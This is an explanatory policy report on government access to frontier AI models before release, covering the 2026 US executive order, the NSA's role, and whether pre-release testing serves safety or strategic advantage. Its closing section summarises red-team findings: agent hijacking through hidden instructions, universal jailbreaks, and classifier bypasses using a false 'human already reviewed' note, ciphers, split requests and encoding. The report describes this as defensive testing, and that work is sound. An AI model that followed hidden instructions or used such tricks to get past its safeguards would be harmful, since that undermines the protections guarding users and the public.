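# Government access to AI models before release: safety testing and strategic advantage

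## What pre-release access is and how governments obtained it

Pre-release access is a government's use of an AI model before the developer releases it to outside partners or the public. Britain and the United States have sought this access since 2023, mostly through voluntary agreements with developers, so that government testers could look for dangers before a model was widely used. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that added another route for models with advanced hacking ability and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role. Developers may let the federal government use such a model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company.

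Federal officials reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the review a "productive process". Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" cybersecurity level of its own risk framework. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

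An agency with such a model can measure how dangerous it is and tell the developer which safeguards need work. It can also use the model to find and repair flaws in the government's own networks, or to find flaws in software that another country's ministries run and keep those flaws secret. The work is much the same until someone decides what to do with a result, because a foreign ministry and an American hospital may run the same operating system. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations headquarters, said in Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) that if the United States exploits a flaw in an adversary's network, it will have to defend its own infrastructure against the same flaw.

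The NSA may already be doing some of this. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency is experimentally using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model. Unnamed current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using it to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well it identified weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

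### Frontier models, zero-days and how testers look for them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. It can become good at hacking without its developer intending it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe their tests at Anthropic of the first version of Mythos. They write that the company had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Those improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws, so a government cannot get access to such a model's defensive skills without also getting access to its offensive ones.

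A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to do so. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had survived for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The maintainers have patched that flaw, but at the time of the announcement, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues had found were fully patched. Knowing about a flaw is valuable until people install a patch for it.

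Testers measure such skills with capability evaluations, which show what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it. Older hacking evaluations had stopped being informative because Mythos Preview solved most of the problems in them, and because a model may simply remember the answer to a published problem. The Anthropic team therefore had it look for flaws that nobody had reported. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system without internet access and asked the model to find a security flaw. It read the code, formed guesses and ran the program to check them. A fresh instance of the model then judged whether each report was real and interesting, and human specialists checked the serious ones before the team told the software's maintainers. Contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

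If the model is capable, an evaluation of this kind gives the tester a list of real zero-days. Carlini and colleagues count that as a benefit, since they can disclose the flaws and get them fixed. When a government runs the test, even properly and in good faith, it also produces material that an intelligence service would like to have.

Government testers often work with a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with some or all of its refusals and filters removed. The reason is practical. If a model declines to write an attack, the tester has learned something about the refusal and very little about whether the model could have written the attack. Developers frequently supply such copies to the American testing body, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of May 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.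 The government's copy can thus be more useful for dangerous work than anything the public will later receive. (How much to hand over, and on what terms, is a separate decision for the developer and the agency.)

### The agencies

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office within the Commerce Department's NIST. It leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is also a civilian government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks.

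The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. It protects national security systems, which carry the government's most sensitive military and intelligence work, and collects foreign intelligence from communications and computer networks. Both missions require finding software flaws. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, has only a defensive mission. It helps protect civilian federal networks and supports the operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.

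The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, is responsible for cyber policy across these agencies. In late April 2026 the office met with technology and cybersecurity companies, and separately with their trade groups, to discuss the security concerns raised by Mythos Preview. According to two unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the office had also discussed putting the Pentagon in charge of safety testing for AI that federal, state and local governments deploy.

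Agencies received Mythos Preview at different times. By 28 April the NSA and CAISI had it and CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Anthropic had briefed senior CISA officials on the model, an unnamed company official told Defense One, but CISA did not receive full access until around 10 June, according to unnamed people cited in DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The White House had still not set clear parameters for what CISA should do with it. By those dates, the NSA had the model at least six weeks before CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks, had full access. Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which were among the first private partners to receive the model, were also at least six weeks ahead of CISA.

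### From Bletchley to five agreements

Testing before release became a shared aim of governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the heads of the main AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In its chair's summary, the UK government described the outcome as an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released".

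The fuller record of that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. The participants acknowledged that potential risks need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and the governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations happen. The governments planned to share results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where a model would be used. No participant committed to hand over a particular model by a particular date. Britain launched its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the summit. Its first task was to prepare for the models due in 2024.

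On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up at NIST. The institute would receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The stated purpose was research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner in giving the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding.

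The institute had obtained models in order to make them safer, but in 2025 it also took on the job of telling the government how the United States compared with its rivals. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI, complaining that national security had too long been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) keeps the testing of American models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among the institute's duties. It adds assessments of adversaries' AI systems and of "the state of international AI competition". CAISI is also to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence community on evaluations, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

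In practice the testing continued. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, which brought the number of developers to five (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). According to NIST, the parties had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

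The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. The agreements are meant, among other things, to support voluntary product improvements by the companies and to give the government a clear picture of international AI competition. Some of this is sensible, since a civilian office is unlikely to have the classified knowledge it needs to judge, for example, a model's capabilities in weapons design. But it also means that access granted to CAISI is not limited to a small civilian team.

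### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. In May he had rejected an earlier draft, which proposed a 90-day preview, a few hours before a planned ceremony. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". Both remarks appear in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The 30-day window was thus a commercial compromise, and neither man defended it as the time that testers need.

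Section 1 of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out its policy. The government is to work with the private sector to modernise public and private information systems and harden them against attack, and to protect American intellectual property from adversaries. The policy also aims "to cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities". Just before this policy statement, Trump promises a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance".

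"Capabilities" could mean better tools for a water company's security staff, a stronger AI industry, or better tools for spies. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not make clear which is meant. It does cite the administration's March 2026 cyber strategy, which calls for making the most of American cyber capabilities "for both offensive and defensive missions". But that strategy is background to the order, not part of it, so it is weak evidence of what the access is for.

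Section 2 is almost entirely about defence. Officials must prioritise protecting national security systems, military networks and civilian federal networks. CISA must help states, local authorities and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain security tools, which may include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Treasury is to work with industry to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and gets patches distributed. The section does not require agencies to tell the clearinghouse about flaws they find using a pre-release model.

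Section 3 deals with the models themselves, and officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to carry it out. Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with other offices, to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read literally, this means that the Director sets the threshold. Defense One and the law firm Ropes & Gray both take it to mean that the Director also decides whether each model is covered, which is probably how it works in practice. The order itself does not define a covered model, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*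 (2026).

Because the test covers only cyber skill, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the category, even though CAISI's remit includes biological weapons. Developers may learn the government's assessment only "as appropriate", so a company might not know beforehand whether its model will fall into the category. Ropes & Gray also note that the role went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. This may cause trouble for foreign developers, whose home governments may not like them submitting models to American signals intelligence. Meanwhile, CAISI's public role may have shrunk. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) refers to reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

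Under Section 3(b), officials design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations chosen to receive a restricted model before general release, such as software makers or infrastructure operators.

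The clause provides for government access up to 30 days before the developer's private partners get the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, therefore calls it an exclusive preview for the US government. Breaking Defense misread the clause as giving agencies and partners the same 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, federal users could start on 2 August. They would have the model 30 days before any other outsider and 60 days before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer who offered three would still comply with the order. The clause also assumes that the developer will release to partners before the public, which not every company does.

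Under the last part of section 3(b), developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for selecting partners and no procedure for companies that are not selected.

Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models, but people still dispute how voluntary the scheme is. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a developer can be designated even if it refuses to hand over its model. Ropes & Gray expect that once most large developers take part, the rest will feel pressure to follow. The Congressional Research Service worries instead that major developers may stay out and leave gaps. It suggests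 that Congress consider the order alongside the administration's other methods, which have included requiring Anthropic to suspend access to an advanced model. Competitors that saw this happen may not feel entirely free to refuse.

Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 is the usual clause stating that the order creates no rights enforceable against the United States, so a developer who thought an agency had misused its model could not sue under the order alone.

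The order's only limits on misuse are in one phrase of section 3(b), which makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks, intellectual property, nondisclosure and "use". The order does not explain these requirements. Most of them protect the developer against leaks and theft, and only the undefined term "use" could limit the government's own purposes. The order neither confines access to testing nor authorises intelligence operations. The details may be in the framework, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised in August. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) reviewed it in *The Many Open Questions*.

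Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the defence and intelligence agencies to work with companies so that national security staff can widely use the most advanced frontier models. The memorandum concerns AI adoption in general, and agencies could comply using only released models. But it also covers the NSA, whose deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." He did not say whether any developer had yet supplied an unreleased one. If one had, an analyst who used it in the first week to look for a way into a foreign government's network would not violate the published order. Other law would still apply, as would any "use" terms the developer had negotiated.

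## Telling safety use from strategic advantage

The published order does not separate testing a model from spying with it, so anyone judging such an arrangement has to look at what the agency does during the access window. This is difficult because testing a model's hacking ability takes the same skills as using it to hack, and yields many of the same products.

### What a test leaves behind

Testing whether a model can break into a computer requires letting it try, and how much an intelligence service could reuse from the test depends on the target. The least reusable results come from tests in which evaluators build an artificial network, plant known flaws in it and count how many stages of an attack the model completes. These tests produce a score and a record of the attempts, on a network nobody uses. If evaluators point the model at real software, as Anthropic's testers did with Mythos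 Preview, they may find zero-days. If they then ask for proof that the flaws matter, they also get programs that exploit them.

Testers also learn how to get the best hacking performance out of a model and which targets defeat it, which are less obvious by-products of their work. A model that fails at first may succeed after fifty careful attempts, so a conscientious tester refines the instructions, gives the model extra tools and lets it retry, a process called elicitation. An operator would have to do the same work before a mission. If a government told its testers to try less hard, they would underestimate the model, and the public would be worse off.

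Some military testing is even closer to operational use. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence policy publication, calls reasoning benchmarks "the easy part" and gives more weight to whether American operators decide better and act faster when they use the systems. This is a sensible way to choose what the armed forces should buy, since nobody can know whether a planning tool helps commanders until some have used it. But such a test measures the strategic advantage itself, and it also trains the people who will exploit that advantage.

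### Four uses of one model

Suppose a government receives a model on 1 March, and nobody else outside the developer gets it until 31 March. The government could use that month in four ways.

Safety testing looks for dangers in a model so that the developer can fix them or the public can prepare. For example, civilian testers might discover that the model refuses to write ransomware (a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) when asked directly, but writes it for a user who splits the request into twelve innocent-looking questions. They would tell the developer, who would fix the flaw before release.

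A defensive head start is time to protect one's own systems before others can attack them with the same tool. In this example, the country's tax authority uses the model to search the software it runs, finds a hundred flaws and fixes them.

An offensive head start means using the model against others who do not have it yet. An intelligence agency might use it to find a flaw in a foreign ministry's mail server, tell nobody and read the ministry's mail.

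An economic head start benefits firms. A trade ministry might arrange early access for a domestic security company, which would then be selling a product before its foreign competitors had seen the model. Such access is already worth money. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Developers choose the recipients in the programmes Axios describes. But the White House order lets the government help select trusted partners, so officials could favour a national champion without breaking any published rule.

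One discovery can serve several of these uses within a week. A flaw in a popular office router might be reported as a test result on Monday, fixed on the tax authority's network on Tuesday and used to break into another country's foreign ministry on Wednesday. It therefore makes more sense to label particular uses as "safety" or "advantage" than to label a whole model or agency.

American policy documents combine safety and strategic uses. The Congressional Research Service observes that the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) states the strategic aim more directly. It promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", and it tells the defence and intelligence agencies to change their purchasing to close the gap between the models available to the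 public and those available to their own staff. Armed forces normally seek advantages, and a president can say so without scandal, but an agency that uses early access for this purpose should not describe it as safety testing.

### The equal-access test

One way to separate the two uses is to ask whether a government would still have a given benefit if every other state had received the same model, on the same terms and on the same day. If the benefit would remain, it is a safety benefit; if it would vanish, it is positional, meaning that the government had it only because others went without. The test is hypothetical, so applying it does not require sharing a dangerous unreleased model with hostile states.

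The ransomware finding passes easily. The developer would close the same gap no matter who else was testing the model, and testers in other countries might find more gaps. Equal access would let a hostile state misuse its own copy in March. Repairing the public version would not prevent that, but it would still protect people from misuse by everyone who gets the model later.

The agency reading the foreign ministry's mail would lose most of its benefit. With the same model, the ministry could have searched its own server on 1 March and fixed the flaw. A third country could also have found the flaw and used it against the agency's own government, if that government ran the same software. The security company would lose its benefit too, because its competitors would have started on the same day, and any success it still had would be due to its engineers.

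The test gives no clear answer for the tax authority's use of the model as a whole. Suppose its staff need 20 days to fix the hundred flaws, and a hostile service with the same model would need 10 days to find one of them and build an attack. If only the authority's government has the model, the staff finish on 21 March, before the hostile service has started. Under equal access, the hostile service is ready on 11 March, and the authority is open to attack for ten days. From 21 March onwards, the authority is equally secure in both cases, provided nobody broke in during those ten days. The lasting repair therefore passes the test, but the ten days of avoided exposure fail it.

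The authority's next step matters more than the label. If it reports the flaws to the software's maker, the resulting patches also protect hospitals, small firms and tax offices abroad, and most of the benefit would remain if others had the same access. If it changes its own settings and tells nobody, everyone else stays exposed, and colleagues in the intelligence service could exploit the same flaws elsewhere. A government that patches its own systems first and reports the flaws soon afterwards still seems to be using its access for safety, though how soon it should report them is a matter of judgement.

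The test can also mistake a strategic advantage for a safety benefit. If the foreign ministry belongs to a poor country with three security staff, none of whom has time to use the model, equal access would change little. The agency would still be reading the ministry's mail, so its benefit would remain without making anyone safer. A safety benefit therefore has to survive equal access and also protect someone. Outsiders will rarely see enough to judge this directly, but three questions with more observable answers can help.

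Whether the findings reach the developer helps distinguish safety testing from strategic use. According to a New York Times report relayed in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The American order is close to that design, so the developer is the main party able to act on a bad result before release. A finding that stays inside an agency does not improve the model. Yet officials may keep their cyber assessments to themselves, and Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained, in a post that Breaking Defense (2026) quotes, of a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest". Keeping some of the benchmark secret is reasonable, because a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, but this does not justify withholding the flaws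 that testers find.

Whether access ends when testing ends can help show if its purpose is safety or strategic advantage. An evaluation finishes with a report, whereas intelligence work has no natural end date. The White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system, or prevent its use, once personnel depend on it for their missions. This instruction covers systems that agencies have adopted, not test copies. But analysts who keep using a test copy may come to depend on it, and the developer could then find it hard to get back.

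One question is who holds the access. A civilian testing office does not break into foreign networks, while the NSA, according to unnamed officials, is already trying Mythos on both defensive and foreign-intelligence tasks. Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said humans would "double-, triple-check" its use of models for compliance with the law. That assurance is useful, especially to Americans worried about surveillance, but it does not help distinguish safety use from use for strategic advantage, because an operation against a foreign ministry can be lawful under American law. Kosiba also did not explain what kind of access he had in mind. Defense One points out that the word could cover use through a service the company controls, a copy inside a government system, or access for testing the security of classified networks. A company can usually see how customers use a service it runs but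 may see nothing of a copy on a classified network. The War on the Rocks essay asks for "verified, logged, and auditable access" to full-strength cyber tools for qualified defenders. Such logs would let an inspector check all three questions without relying on anyone's assurance.

### The case for a national lead

A positional benefit may still be good. Many supporters of early access would accept all of this but reply that an American lead over China is itself a safety measure, so failing the equal-access test is not a serious objection to early access.

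Supporters of giving intelligence agencies AI hacking tools argue that rivals will build them whatever Washington does. Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, told a conference in May 2026 that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One (2026). His party opposes the administration on much else, so the view is not limited to the White House. Axios reported that by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already matching Mythos Preview, and Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up. If adversaries will soon have a comparable model, an agency gains nothing by declining to learn how to use one.

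Supporters add that defenders need time, because a capable model finds flaws faster than people can repair them. The early results of restricted release are impressive. R&D World (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Across roughly 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 serious zero-days. If criminals had received the model on the same day, they would probably have exploited some of those flaws before defenders could fix them.

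But these results come from private companies, and they support giving defenders a lead more than giving one country a lead. A repaired Firefox protects a user in Shanghai as well as one in Chicago. The researchers who coined the term "differential access" in 2025 defined it as a strategy for tilting the cybersecurity balance towards defence, which is a different aim from tilting it towards the United States. In a later Lawfare article, they argue that neither Anthropic's small group of partners nor OpenAI's wider, tiered programme has a concrete plan for turning access into defensive capacity where organisations need it most. For example, a water utility with no security staff gets nothing from a month's head start unless someone does the repairs for it.

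The better argument for involving government is that developers may overlook organisations that need help. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes that the launch partners in Anthropic's programme included 12 major technology firms, while federal agencies and infrastructure operators appeared less involved. Developers also choose partners without seeing classified intelligence that might show who is most at risk. A government could direct help to a threatened port or power company that no developer had considered. To do this, it would need early access to the model, or at least influence over who else gets it, but it would not need a month of exclusive access first.

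The remaining argument is that a lead leaves room for caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its systems safe, while a country level with a rival cannot. A country six months ahead could delay a dangerous model for three months and still be ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, and then bring in other countries by sharing the benefits. For anyone who thinks an authoritarian state would use such a lead to entrench itself, who leads matters at least as much as how carefully they test their models.

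A lead in AI gives the leader time to be cautious, but the leader may not use it. The record in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public while its partners repaired software, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner's argument would predict. But Trump rejected the 90-day preview partly to protect the American lead over China, which made the lead a reason to test for less time. Supporters can fairly answer that 30 days of access is more than the government would have had without an order. Even so, a leader who treats every delay as a threat to the lead will never feel far enough ahead to slow down for safety.

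### The case against

Critics of exclusive access argue first that it speeds up the AI race, which a lead was supposed to make safer. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of the June order and memorandum by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes this argument. The researchers expect one country's faster adoption of AI in military and intelligence work to prompt others to adjust and catch up. They add that states see little of how their competitors deploy AI and, unlike in nuclear arms control, have no mature channels for reporting an incident or calming a crisis. An agency's secret use of unreleased models would make this worse, because rivals would have to guess at a capability they could not examine. The mechanism is plausible, even though Chinese academics have an obvious interest in American restraint.

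Some evidence points to alarm in Beijing. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, a summary of a press report based on unnamed sources, describes Chinese officials who see models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and ask why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes. The Next Web cites other unnamed people who say officials are drafting possible responses in case Washington moves first, including sanctions and adding American AI firms to a restricted list. These reports show fear and preparation for retaliation, but not that Chinese developers sped up because the NSA had early access. Most of the anxiety seems to be about Mythos existing at all.

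The best reply from supporters of a lead is that the race was already under way. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports on a September 2026 advisory from the FBI, the NSA and CISA. It said that Chinese developers including DeepSeek and Alibaba had been distilling American frontier models, or training their own models on those models' answers, since at least late 2024, likely with their government's awareness. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. If the agencies are right, the effort to catch up began well over a year before Mythos, and American restraint over pre-release access would hardly have stopped it. Distillation also limits the value of a lead, because outsiders can start querying a model once it is on sale, though not while only a government and its developer hold it.

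Exclusive access may also make rivals distrust testing itself. A test result is useful to another government only if that government believes it. It has little reason to believe an agency that benefits from withholding some findings, and would have even less reason to submit its own developers' models. Restricted release already causes resentment. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates a Chinese commentator who imagines Anthropic asking foreign companies to wire payment, then ranking them for protection by the amount paid and an internal "values-alignment score". This is satire about a company, but a foreign ministry could easily believe the same of an intelligence agency.

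Allies can also lose access. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, but dropped the request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Any developer that complied would have gone without testing by one of the few other government bodies able to look for dangers in its model. This directly harms safety, and it came from wanting to keep models at home. Defenders of exclusivity reply that each additional holder increases the risk of a leak. They are right, but the same is true of each additional American agency.

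The last objection, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), is about power at home. Anyone trying to seize or keep power illegally has so far needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do these people's work would remove that check. They also warn that a small group could get exclusive access to capabilities in areas such as cyber operations, weapons development and strategic planning that nobody else in the country could match. They recommend spreading access among several institutions that can check one another.

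Thirty days of early access to a hacking model is far from enough for officials to stage a coup. The risk becomes serious if officials have much more capable models than everyone else, or if early access becomes permanent without public notice. The equal-access test cannot detect this risk because it only compares states. Giving every government the same model on the same day would pass the test, but each government would still gain an advantage over its own legislature, courts and press.

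Milder forms of concentration are already visible. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and export controls may concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, while diverting money and attention from patching and better infrastructure. Jaya Baloo, chief operating and security officer of the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

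Supporters of a lead can reply that it is better for an elected government to hold it than a private company, and that the June memorandum forbids using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and makes commanders answerable for its use. The Fudan researchers object that the memorandum does not settle whether Congress, the courts or the executive decides where those limits lie. They cite Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who thinks the scheme depends on how agencies carry it out. The memorandum also bans company "off switches", which limits a developer's ability to stop an unlawful order by refusing.

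However, the United States could address the objection about power at home without giving up a lead over China. Congress could arrange for a civilian tester, the agency that defends civilian networks and an inspector answerable to Congress to receive a model on the same day as the NSA. Parts of the government other than the NSA would then know what the model could do, and China would be no closer to having it.

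## What government testing before release has found

Government testing before release has made some AI models safer, mostly by exposing flaws in the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. Developers fixed many of these flaws, in at least one case within a day. It is less clear that finding them required government testers or access before release. Much of the evidence comes from the developers and testers themselves, who have an interest in describing their joint work as a success. Much is also missing from the public record. NIST's May 2026 announcement did not say what CAISI's more than 40 evaluations had found, and officials have reportedly told the center to stop publishing.

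Readers can assess each published result by asking whether the testers needed access before release or secret government knowledge, and whether a private evaluator could have found the same thing afterwards. A flaw that a security company could have found a month after release is still worth finding, but it does little to justify giving a state exclusive use of the model.

### Holes in the safeguards

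The best-documented cases are from 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf, that July and found two software flaws. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections, but the testers then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

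The problem was serious and quickly fixed, but the case is weak evidence for giving governments access before release. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the product worked, but the team attacked the released version. Its methods came from cybersecurity and machine learning, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that they relied on classified information. A good private security firm could probably have found the same flaws, though it might have taken longer without early access.

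UK AISI's work with OpenAI makes a better case. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in this case about biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on what counts as misuse. It let them read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep trying.

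The testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and they would attack it again. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed those settings. It also trained some of its classifiers further, the programs that label content as harmful or harmless. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was finished.

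At least some of these repairs depended on early access, because the testers worked on prototypes that the public did not have. It is harder to show that the repairs required a government tester. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI also had 16 researchers with relevant doctorates attack ChatGPT Agent. They submitted 110 attempts, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and engineers used the findings to make fixes before launch. UK AISI had deeper access than an ordinary outside tester, but OpenAI could have given a private firm the same access under contract.

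Government testers also found ways past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Adding a note that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the content could get it past the classifier entirely. Testers also disguised harmful requests with ciphers, or split them into pieces that looked harmless separately.

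Anthropic patched the false-review trick. Testers also found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges by encoding them, and the company redesigned its safeguards to block the whole class of attack. Such a redesign is presumably much easier before customers depend on the system. Anthropic says testers found flaws both before and after deployment, but it does not say when they found this one.

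UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has the widest scope, drawing on research into more than 30 frontier systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. It also compared the biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert found a working attack on one in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than 7 hours to develop a new attack on the other.

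Government testing does not fully explain that improvement, which UK AISI attributes to several steps companies took, including new safety training, real-time monitoring and more effort to find and fix jailbreaks. Progress was also uneven. Some recent models were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and safeguards outside biology were often much weaker. Testing before release seems to have made certain attacks harder, but it has not led to a model that experts could not jailbreak.

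### A filter for nuclear questions

Secret knowledge was more important in Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Anthropic, the NNSA and Energy Department laboratories built a classifier to detect attempts to use Claude for nuclear misuse. Anthropic has deployed it on real Claude conversations and says early data suggests it works well. The company planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers.

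A private evaluator would have struggled to develop such a filter alone. It must allow a student's question about how a reactor works but block a request for help with a weapon, and much of the knowledge needed to tell the two apart accurately is classified. Anthropic says the government provides expertise in the subject and industry provides skill in the technology.

However, the NNSA could have contributed that expertise without a month of exclusive access to an unreleased model. The filter screens conversations with a product already in use, and officials could have helped to build it before or after release. The published case that relied most on government knowledge therefore depended very little on early access, so an arrangement meant only to bring in such knowledge could do so without a long period of exclusive access.

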